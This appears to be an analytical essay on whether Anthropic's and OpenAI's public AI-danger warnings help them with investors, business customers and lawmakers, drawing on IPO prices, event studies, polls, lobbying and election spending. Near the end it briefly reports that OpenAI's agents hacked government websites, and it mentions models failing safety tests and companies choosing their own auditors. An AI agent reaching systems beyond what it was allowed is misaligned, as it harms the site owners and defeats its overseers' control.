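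Amodei nevertheless kept warning in public. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, he published a 4,000-word essay urging the industry to slow down and asking for more regulation, and later that month he spoke about the dangers of AI at the United Nations. Such an essay is at least an unusual way to promote a company's shares. If it was meant to do that, as the critics' argument would imply, Anthropic was taking a legal risk by publishing it, though the company evidently did not expect the SEC to see the essay that way.

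### Analysts disagree

Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, praised the company for disclosing the risks so early. In the same television interview he played the warnings down, saying that people were reacting to a draft. He wanted the IPO to succeed, so his praise shows how an investor might present the warnings to other investors, but not that the warnings attracted anyone. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management liked the disclosures because they tell people what they are buying, which is praise for American securities law as much as for Anthropic.

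In the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research argued that investors should ask how models that behave badly could affect the company's ability to grow, and that small investors had every reason to question its path. The historian Margaret O'Mara compared Anthropic with the companies that went public in the dotcom boom, which could promise "big, safe growth".

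Some investors may worry less about the danger than about what Anthropic's founders would do to prevent it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to put a lower value on the shares. The seven founders also hold a special share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, so the other shareholders can't stop them if they decide to delay a profitable model. Anthropic said in the filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term.

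According to Rolfes, safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so businesses may choose the company because they trust it, but an accident would also damage it more than it would damage a company that had promised less.

### What happened to the price

The price record does not settle the disagreement. The valuations in the table come from Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation*. Some of the first day's prices come from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and most of the later prices come from the German report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

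| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation or share price |
|---|---|---|
| May | Private investors buy in | $965 billion |
| Early October | Investors discuss the IPO | Up to $2 trillion |
| Later in October | Anthropic briefs investors on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November | Technology shares fall sharply | $1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 19 November | Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
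| 19 November | Close | Just over $97 |
| 25 November | Lowest price of the day | $73.85 |
| 30 November | Close, after Anthropic announces a delay in training | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 |

Reporters had seen the draft filing by the end of September, and the L.A. Times found that 80 of its 261 pages dealt with risks. Only days later, investors were discussing the highest valuation, $2 trillion. The dire language had not deterred them, but it may not have impressed them either, since a plainer document might have led to the same figure or a higher one.

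The later decline has other likely causes. The estimates first came down after Anthropic showed investors that its revenue had grown by about 45 per cent in three months, which was disappointing for Anthropic, though it would be extraordinary for most companies. Then, on 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell more than 5 per cent, its worst day in 19 months. Investors were worried about the cost of data centres and expected closer scrutiny of them after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. Anthropic had been warning about extinction throughout, so the warnings do not explain why its valuation fell from $2 trillion to little more than half that from one month to the next.

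The estimates also came mostly from unnamed investors who planned to buy the shares and wanted to pay less. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow*, describes a document that Anthropic sent to bankers with a price range of $70 to $80 a share and then withdrew as inaccurate. The final price was $83. At $111.50 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue, so $83 implies a value of nearly $1.5 trillion. One investor had recently called $1.5 trillion a stretch. The earlier figures may have been based on a different share count, but investors seem to have been willing to pay more than they told reporters.

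The first-day jump doesn't show that buyers liked the warnings. Companies and their banks often set the offer price low enough to make a rise likely, and Altman told the news site Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic was also the first publicly traded company devoted to developing frontier models. A buyer who thought the talk of extinction was nonsense might still have wanted the shares for that reason alone.

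### The day of the training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This looks like excellent evidence that caution pays, because investors bid up the shares even though delaying a new model ought to reduce a company's revenue.

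But investors had other reasons to buy on the same day. MSCI was adding Anthropic to a share index that many funds copy, and those funds had to buy the shares around the close of trading. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), the price had risen roughly 11 per cent the previous Friday and was up more than 3 per cent before trading opened on Monday. A Chinese market report, 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), adds that several brokers had just published their first ratings, all "buy", and that the earlier fall below $83 had attracted bargain hunters. It also suggests that Amodei's safety proposals eased some investors' worries.

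Investors may have thought that a cautious company would have an easier time with regulators. They may also have decided that a six-week delay did not matter much, or bought for unrelated reasons. The rise makes it unlikely that the announcement badly frightened investors. It can't show that the announcement helped, because nobody knows how much the shares would have risen without it.

### Event studies

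Economists try to solve this problem with an *event study*, which compares a share's return around an event with the return they would have expected on an ordinary day. They first estimate how the share usually moves with a benchmark, such as a stock index, and then subtract the expected movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the benchmark doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the benchmark. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the benchmark rises by 1 per cent, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If the share falls by 4 per cent instead, its abnormal return is −5.2 per cent. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the estimated effect of the event.

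*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to news that Anthropic's AI could modernise old business software written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s that many banks still use. The study covers 31 companies from one trading day before 24 February 2026 to one day after, with seven large software companies as the benchmark. Eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems lost an average of 6.39 per cent relative to the benchmark, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Sixteen financial companies that use such systems lost 2.61 per cent, which is a little odd because cheaper modernisation should save them money. The paper presents its findings as exploratory.

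The study may also have underestimated the effect because of its benchmark. Software shares in general had been falling that month because investors feared competition from AI. If the same news also lowered the share prices of the seven benchmark companies, the other companies lost more than the study measured.

The larger problem with using this as evidence about warnings is that Anthropic had announced a useful ability, not a danger. Other event studies have the same limitation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around a release, shares that usually rise with AI use did better than shares that do not. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) looks at government bonds as well as shares, but its events are also model releases.

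The restricted release of Claude Mythos in April combined a new ability with a danger message. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) reports that software shares fell sharply on 9 April, two days after the announcement. Investors apparently took the warning as proof that the model was powerful, as the critics would predict. But Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reports that software shares also fell on 3 February, when Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work without a danger message. The new ability alone could therefore have caused the fall in April. A better test would compare two equally capable models, only one of which was called dangerous by its maker.

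*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closer to studying danger itself. It uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, published between 2016 and 2025, to test whether shares that move with news about a given risk earn different returns. Four groups of risks had enough coverage to study: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation was consistently linked to returns, and the paper connects this mainly with news about regulation. Because the study covers newspaper articles and the whole US stock market, it cannot show what happens to an AI company that issues its own warning.

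Researchers will have to wait until May 2027 to study Anthropic's own shares in the same way as the COBOL study, which estimated normal behaviour from prices about 120 to 20 trading days before each event. Anthropic won't have 120 days of prices until then. Its share price has also been very volatile. If it typically moves 8 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to warnings, the usual variation over three days is about 14 per cent (8 × √3). A single warning would then have to move the price by about twice that, 28 per cent, for researchers to confidently distinguish its effect from chance. Detecting smaller effects would take many warnings, preferably on days without other important news.

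### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and Axios expected it to publish its S-1 before Anthropic set a price. But by the end of September, Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times. The company now plans to list in 2027.

Altman's explanation has some support, because OpenAI held back a new model that same week after it did badly in safety tests. But a company can sell shares without releasing a model. Safety might still be a reason to wait if Altman feared that shareholders would press OpenAI to release models too early. Waiting also spared OpenAI from having to describe the failed tests to the public in an S-1 that autumn, which would have been a more self-interested reason.

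*Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions OpenAI's delay in a story about investors retreating from AI. The fall in technology shares may have given OpenAI another reason to wait, but it can't have caused the original decision, because its worst day came about five weeks after Altman's signal.

OpenAI also had another way to raise money. Mint reports that it was seeking private investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. This made postponing the IPO a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a company running out of cash, so the delay is only modest evidence that Altman's stated reason, safety, was the real one.

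## Customers and public opinion

A danger message reaches both business buyers and the general public, but the two groups have different things at stake. A manager who buys AI hopes to profit from it and wants protection if it goes wrong. Most of the public will never sign a contract with an AI company, but they may lose work to its product or live near its data centre. A warning could therefore attract managers and alienate almost everyone else.

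### Selling safety to businesses

A bank that lets an AI model answer its customers has ordinary reasons to prefer a careful supplier. If the model invents a refund policy, the bank loses money, and if it reveals an account number, the bank may face a lawsuit. The manager who chose the model will have to defend the choice, which is easier if the supplier is known for caution. Warnings can help such a supplier by reminding buyers that AI goes wrong.

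Warnings can also make managers afraid to wait. A manager who expects AI to become very powerful may buy it early so that competitors don't get ahead. If the danger is hacking, she may want to use the strongest model to find flaws in her company's software before criminals get a model like it. Project Glasswing was based on this reasoning. But she can buy that protection from any company with a good enough model, including one that has issued no warnings.

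Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei credited Anthropic's commercial success to its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. His company sells these models, so he has an obvious interest in believing that safety wins business customers. But customers would want a controllable model even from a company that had never mentioned extinction.

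Anthropic, the company that warns most, has done very well with businesses. In April 2026 Platformer put its annualised revenue at $30 billion and OpenAI's at $25 billion. Anthropic's figure includes the share of each sale that it passes on to cloud companies, while OpenAI's leaves out Microsoft's share. An anonymous source estimated that OpenAI would add about $8 billion if it counted Anthropic's way, which would put it slightly ahead. But *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that only 6 per cent of American adults used Claude, while 44 per cent used ChatGPT. Anthropic evidently gets most of its money from businesses, so it depends less than OpenAI does on being popular with the public. These figures don't show whether businesses chose Anthropic for its reputation, its prices or the quality of its models.

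*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested what makes people trust an AI company. The participants, who were members of the public and not corporate buyers, each judged 40 short descriptions of imaginary companies. Trust rose most when a company was open about how its technology worked and when it acted on customers' feedback. Following outside standards also helped. Technical performance mattered less, apparently because people assumed the product worked. None of the descriptions included a danger message, and a company could do everything that raised trust without issuing one.

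### A threat to workers and a promise to employers

Warnings about lost jobs are a special case because they also describe a saving for employers. When Amodei warns that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a graduate learns that she may not find work, while an employer who pays 100 junior staff $80,000 a year each sees that he might save $4 million a year. An AI company could charge him much of that. If his competitors make the same cuts and lower their prices, he may have to buy the software to keep up.

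At least one company has openly used the threat of job loss to advertise. *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (Daily Kos, 2025) describes billboards reading "Stop Hiring Humans" from Artisan, which sells AI software for sales departments. Artisan said that it only wanted attention. Its co-founder later wrote that AI could lead to four-day weeks and an income for everyone, and reported receiving thousands of death threats. The billboards are poor evidence about Amodei's motives, because Artisan was urging employers to buy its own product, while Amodei was predicting what AI in general would do, including his competitors' AI.

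Anthropic has its own evidence that the public dislikes this message. According to Coinlive, the company surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 64 per cent named job loss as a leading fear, while only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to steer the technology. A company seeking popularity would have chosen another subject. Amodei may persist because he believes what he says, but Anthropic may also have decided that employers matter more to it than the public does.

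Many workers seem to think AI threatens other people's jobs but not their own. In a 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 59 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, but 69 per cent of those with jobs were not worried about losing theirs. This may help explain why people use AI at work even though they expect it to destroy jobs.

### What Americans told pollsters

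Polls in 2026 found more fear than enthusiasm, although the size of the majority depended on the question. NBC News (2026) asked registered voters to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a later Pew survey about concern and excitement. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

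| Date in 2026 | Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults | Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be positive or negative? | Negative 40%, positive 16%, equally both 31% |
| 17–23 February | Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
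| 27 February–3 March | NBC News | 1,000 registered voters | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, or the risks the benefits? | Risks 57%, benefits 34% |
| 22–28 June | McClain and Park | 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | Concerned 52%, excited 9%, equally both 37% |
| October (published) | Los Angeles Times | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

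NBC's 57 per cent is partly a result of its question, which offered no middle answer. When Gallup offered one in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52 per cent said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39 per cent said it does more harm than good.

AI products are widely used despite these opinions. In the NBC poll, 46 per cent had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones, but 56 per cent had used an AI tool in the past two or three months. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently.

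### What people were reacting to

If company warnings drove public concern, concern should have risen most when the companies warned most. Pew Research Center (2026) has polled Americans on whether they are more concerned or excited about AI since 2021. In December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited, and by early August 2023 52 per cent were. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between those two polls, so the warnings may well have contributed to the rise. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and it isn't possible to tell from the polls how much either contributed.

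After 2023 the warnings continued, but concern did not keep rising. OpenAI used the word "risk" almost twice as often on its website in 2024 as in 2023, yet Pew's measure of public concern has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in October 2026 as in February, although in between Mythos was announced, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. The comparison of those two months is rough, because only Pew reported a large group who were not sure.

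Although Pew's total held steady between 2024 and 2026, concern rose from 39 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Fear of extinction is an unlikely explanation, because extinction would threaten both groups. Worry about jobs is a better explanation, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent over the same period. Quinnipiac University (2026) found an even faster rise in this expectation among adults of all ages, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. But Amodei had warned specifically about entry-level jobs, so some young people may have learned this fear from an AI company.

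CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, though some of them may be pessimistic in general. Most Americans surveyed worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, the danger AI executives often describe, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Similarly, Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, compared 16 fears and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

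People oppose data centres for much more local reasons. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which let people answer "neither", found 49 per cent against and 21 per cent in favour. Support was higher in a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, at 37 per cent, but fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 to a monthly energy bill.

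The effect of chatbot harms on public opinion is harder to trace in the polls. News reports linking chatbots to suicides may have frightened people as much as any executive's warnings did, but a general question about concern can't show how much the reports added.

### Experiments with warnings

Alarming text can change people's opinions of AI within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after a reading session. The 97 people who read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations, and describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views. But the articles were not company announcements, the change may have faded by the following week, and the experiment did not test what people would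 buy.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, measured trust in chatbots as a source of health information. They showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks and gave the others only a standard disclaimer. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so roughly two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust further. The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions. People preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship whether or not they had read the cards.

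The cards described faults in the product, such as wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a warning that a model is too powerful.

### Newport's dilemma

After Anthropic published a report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control, Newport called the AI companies' alarming publicity "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist. He argues that a company that believes its warnings must stop building and try to stop the other laboratories, and that otherwise it is profiting from fear.

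The usual reply is that a careful company may believe the technology is dangerous and still think it is safer to build AI itself than to leave that to others. The Ford comparison obscures this possibility. Ford could end the fires by no longer making the truck that caught fire, but if Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on, and a catastrophe caused by one of them would kill Anthropic's former employees too. The comparison works better for harm that a company's chatbot does to its users, which the company could end by withdrawing the chatbot.

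The argument that a careful company should build AI depends on how its participation changes the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent without the company, and its safety research would lower this to 17 per cent. Building then looks defensible. But if its products also make competitors hurry, and that adds 5 points, the chance becomes 22 per cent and the company should have stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people estimating them have a financial stake in the answer. OpenAI's founders used the same argument about Google in 2015, and some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. If each new company is sure that it is the careful one, the argument leads more companies to join the race.

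The reply also answers only half of Newport's demand. A company that builds only because others would build anyway should want a rule that stops everyone. Amodei has at least urged the whole industry to slow down and asked for more regulation. Altman told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be disastrous, so the reply is a much weaker defense of him.

Newport wants the companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explaining the benefits of their products and promising not to cause existential damage. He says that as a computer scientist he knows useful AI products don't require that risk. If so, the companies could avoid the dilemma by building less ambitious systems, but if he is wrong, following his advice would mean warning the public less without making anyone safer.

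### Backlash and hopeful advertising

Some of the hostility has turned violent. A few days before the attack on Altman's house in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Platformer's columnist argued that AI's builders had helped create the public's disdain by insisting that the technology was imminent and dangerous. That may explain the general fear, but judging by the note, the Indianapolis shooter seems to have had a more local grievance.

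AI companies' paid advertising is mostly hopeful. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of people building their own businesses. The commercials suggest using AI to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. If marketing departments thought fear was the best way to reach consumers, they would presumably have used it. Executives' warnings may still persuade investors and corporate buyers, who do not base their decisions on television commercials.

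The branding columnist Rob Walker thinks the hopeful message is too weak to compete with the warnings. He writes in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* that, at about the time OpenAI was warning of its security tool's dangers, he got an email from ChatGPT suggesting he use the chatbot to "draft a kind text asking to reschedule". He would rather hear about cancer detection and new drugs. Anthropic's survey supports him on this point, since 48 per cent of respondents put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses for AI. However, better advertisements won't address people's concerns about their electricity bills.

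Walker treats AI as a single brand, and the public may see it that way too. But a company that warns keeps the customers it wins, while it shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its competitors. Suppose a warning brings Anthropic $2 billion in new business, and public hostility costs the industry $5 billion, a quarter of which falls on Anthropic. Anthropic would gain a net $0.75 billion, while the industry as a whole would lose $3 billion.

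So a warning could help one company sell to businesses while making the industry less popular. The evidence for the loss of popularity is better, because experiments have shown that alarming messages change opinions, whereas the evidence for the sales benefit is mostly Amodei's own statements and revenue that has other explanations. Anthropic would also suffer some of the damage, because it needs data centres as much as its competitors do and has to get them built in places where most people don't use Claude.

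## Lawmakers and public attention

Some critics think AI companies' public warnings are really aimed at lawmakers. They argue that frightened lawmakers ask the companies for advice, and the companies steer them towards rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. This would be *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Other critics think the warnings get senators and editors worrying about extinction, which leaves them less time for the harm AI is already doing.

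### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

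A week later Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, a California law his company had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

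The exemption matters because the cost of obeying a rule often has little to do with a company's size. If the tests and reports cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), they would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million, but only about 0.14 per cent of the $7 billion a year that Anthropic was then bringing in. The exemption spares the start-up this cost, but a company that has grown to $600 million in revenue would still pay nearly 2 per cent of it, and that company is a more serious competitor than the start-up. The exemption is therefore a good answer to what Sacks said about start-ups, but a weaker answer to the general charge of capture.

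The quarrel resumed in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave new models queueing for approval while China ignored the rules. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He conceded that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

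The comparison is a bit generous to Amodei, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei acknowledged that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the industry. If only a handful of companies can afford to compete, a $10 million rule keeps few others out. That weakens both the claim that the rules do damage and the claim that Anthropic needs them.

### The record on two California bills

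A company that warned of danger in order to shape regulation in its own favor would likely support rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it, oppose rules that were expensive for itself, and try to keep control of the details. The companies' positions on two California bills provide a partial test.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

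OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047. If strict rules entrench the biggest companies, they should have welcomed it, because they could afford to comply and very few others were training models large enough to be covered. Their opposition fits a simpler explanation, that companies dislike expensive rules. Altman's turn against licensing is also hard to explain as an attempt to entrench OpenAI, because by 2025 the company had more competitors that a licence could have kept out.

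SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is milder than SB 1047. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks (their rules for testing models and responding if they prove dangerous) and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill before it passed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a similar federal or European agreement.

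Of all these positions, Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the prediction best. By its own account, the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so the law required little change from Anthropic and more from any competitor that had been doing less. But a company concerned only with safety would also want a law that binds everyone, because publishing its failures voluntarily puts it at a disadvantage against companies that hide theirs. Anthropic gave roughly this reason, writing that without such a law competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be a better test.

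Anthropic has also supported rules that hurt some of its competitors. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company called for strict export controls, which keep advanced chips away from Chinese laboratories. These controls could serve the commercial interests of an American company that sells expensive models. However, Anthropic also stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said meant giving up significant short-term revenue.

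The companies have disagreed about *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. Anthropic would also prefer a single national standard, but it opposed the ban because the ban offered no federal rules in exchange. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

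### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report how much they spend. The figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and, for Google, UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

| Company | What it says about extreme danger | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 |
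|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its former chief scientist dismissed the fears | $5.9 million |
| Google | The company rarely warns, though DeepMind's leaders do | Usually more than $3 million a quarter |
| Nvidia | Its chief executive complains of alarmism | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | Warns regularly | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Warns sometimes | $1.53 million |

Meta spent nearly three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, so a company can lobby heavily without issuing warnings about AI. The comparison is rough because Meta and Google also have older businesses to defend, such as social media and advertising. Nvidia's figure is based on a definition of lobbying from tax law, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's are based on the one in the lobbying law.

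The two companies that warn, Anthropic and OpenAI, are catching up in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic almost tripled its spending from a year earlier, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI almost doubled its own, to $2.22 million, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. They may be responding to threats more than pursuing opportunities. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* connects the rise in the third quarter with criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The government had also cut off Anthropic's best product in June.

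Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. According to UA.News, Anthropic's subjects included children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another.

The antitrust request is hard to interpret. American law forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because such agreements usually raise prices. A joint slowdown by AI laboratories might break that law, so companies would want protection whether they sincerely wanted to slow down or were tired of undercutting one another. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that by June 2026 both companies had suggested an internationally coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's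 condition was that no competitor use the pause to get ahead. A pause on those terms would be safer for the public if the danger is real, but it would also preserve the leading companies' advantage.

### Money for elections

Two networks of super PACs fought each other over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. There was therefore money on both sides in those elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to reporters that all of it was on the side of no regulation.

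Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced the funding of two opposing political networks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. Amodei gave $1 million to its opponent, Public First, which wants stricter ones. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the networks also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws.

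Public First reported spending more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same practice in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main committee backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

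The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the involvement of Brockman, the company's president, and he withdrew a further $25 million donation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put his and his wife's contributions over the whole campaign at $50 million, mostly for Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

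OpenAI's case is nearly the opposite of regulatory capture through strict rules. Its chief executive warned about the technology while its president, Brockman, helped fund the defeat of a man who had regulated it. Brockman was spending his own money, but it is hard to believe he thought strict rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. A critic could still accuse the company of wanting lawmakers to do nothing. In that case, the warnings hindered it by giving opponents something to attack. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their AI risks human extinction.

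Anthropic's political spending, by contrast, was consistent with its warnings. This is evidence against the suspicion that the company says one thing in public and pays for another in private, but not against regulatory capture, because a company that hoped to profit from regulation would also support politicians who wanted to regulate.

Neither network found AI to be a popular cause with voters in November. About two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. About a week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts thought the committees had noticed how much voters disliked the industry.

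### Who chooses the auditors

On 27 September 2026 the Associated Press published an investigation of what Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from their warnings. The Los Angeles Times also ran it, as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies' chief executives had recently declared that frontier models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. But they were promising to write their own audit criteria and pick their own evaluators. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models, noticed that they were not asking for more oversight from that agency.

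A company that picks its own auditor can drop one that finds too many problems, which gives auditors a reason to find fewer. Before the 2008 crash, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. Stosz asked whether evaluators would be able to investigate thoroughly on terms that kept them independent. He now works for Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he would benefit from more outside testing. But he was criticising companies that his employer works with, and Transluce had just revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

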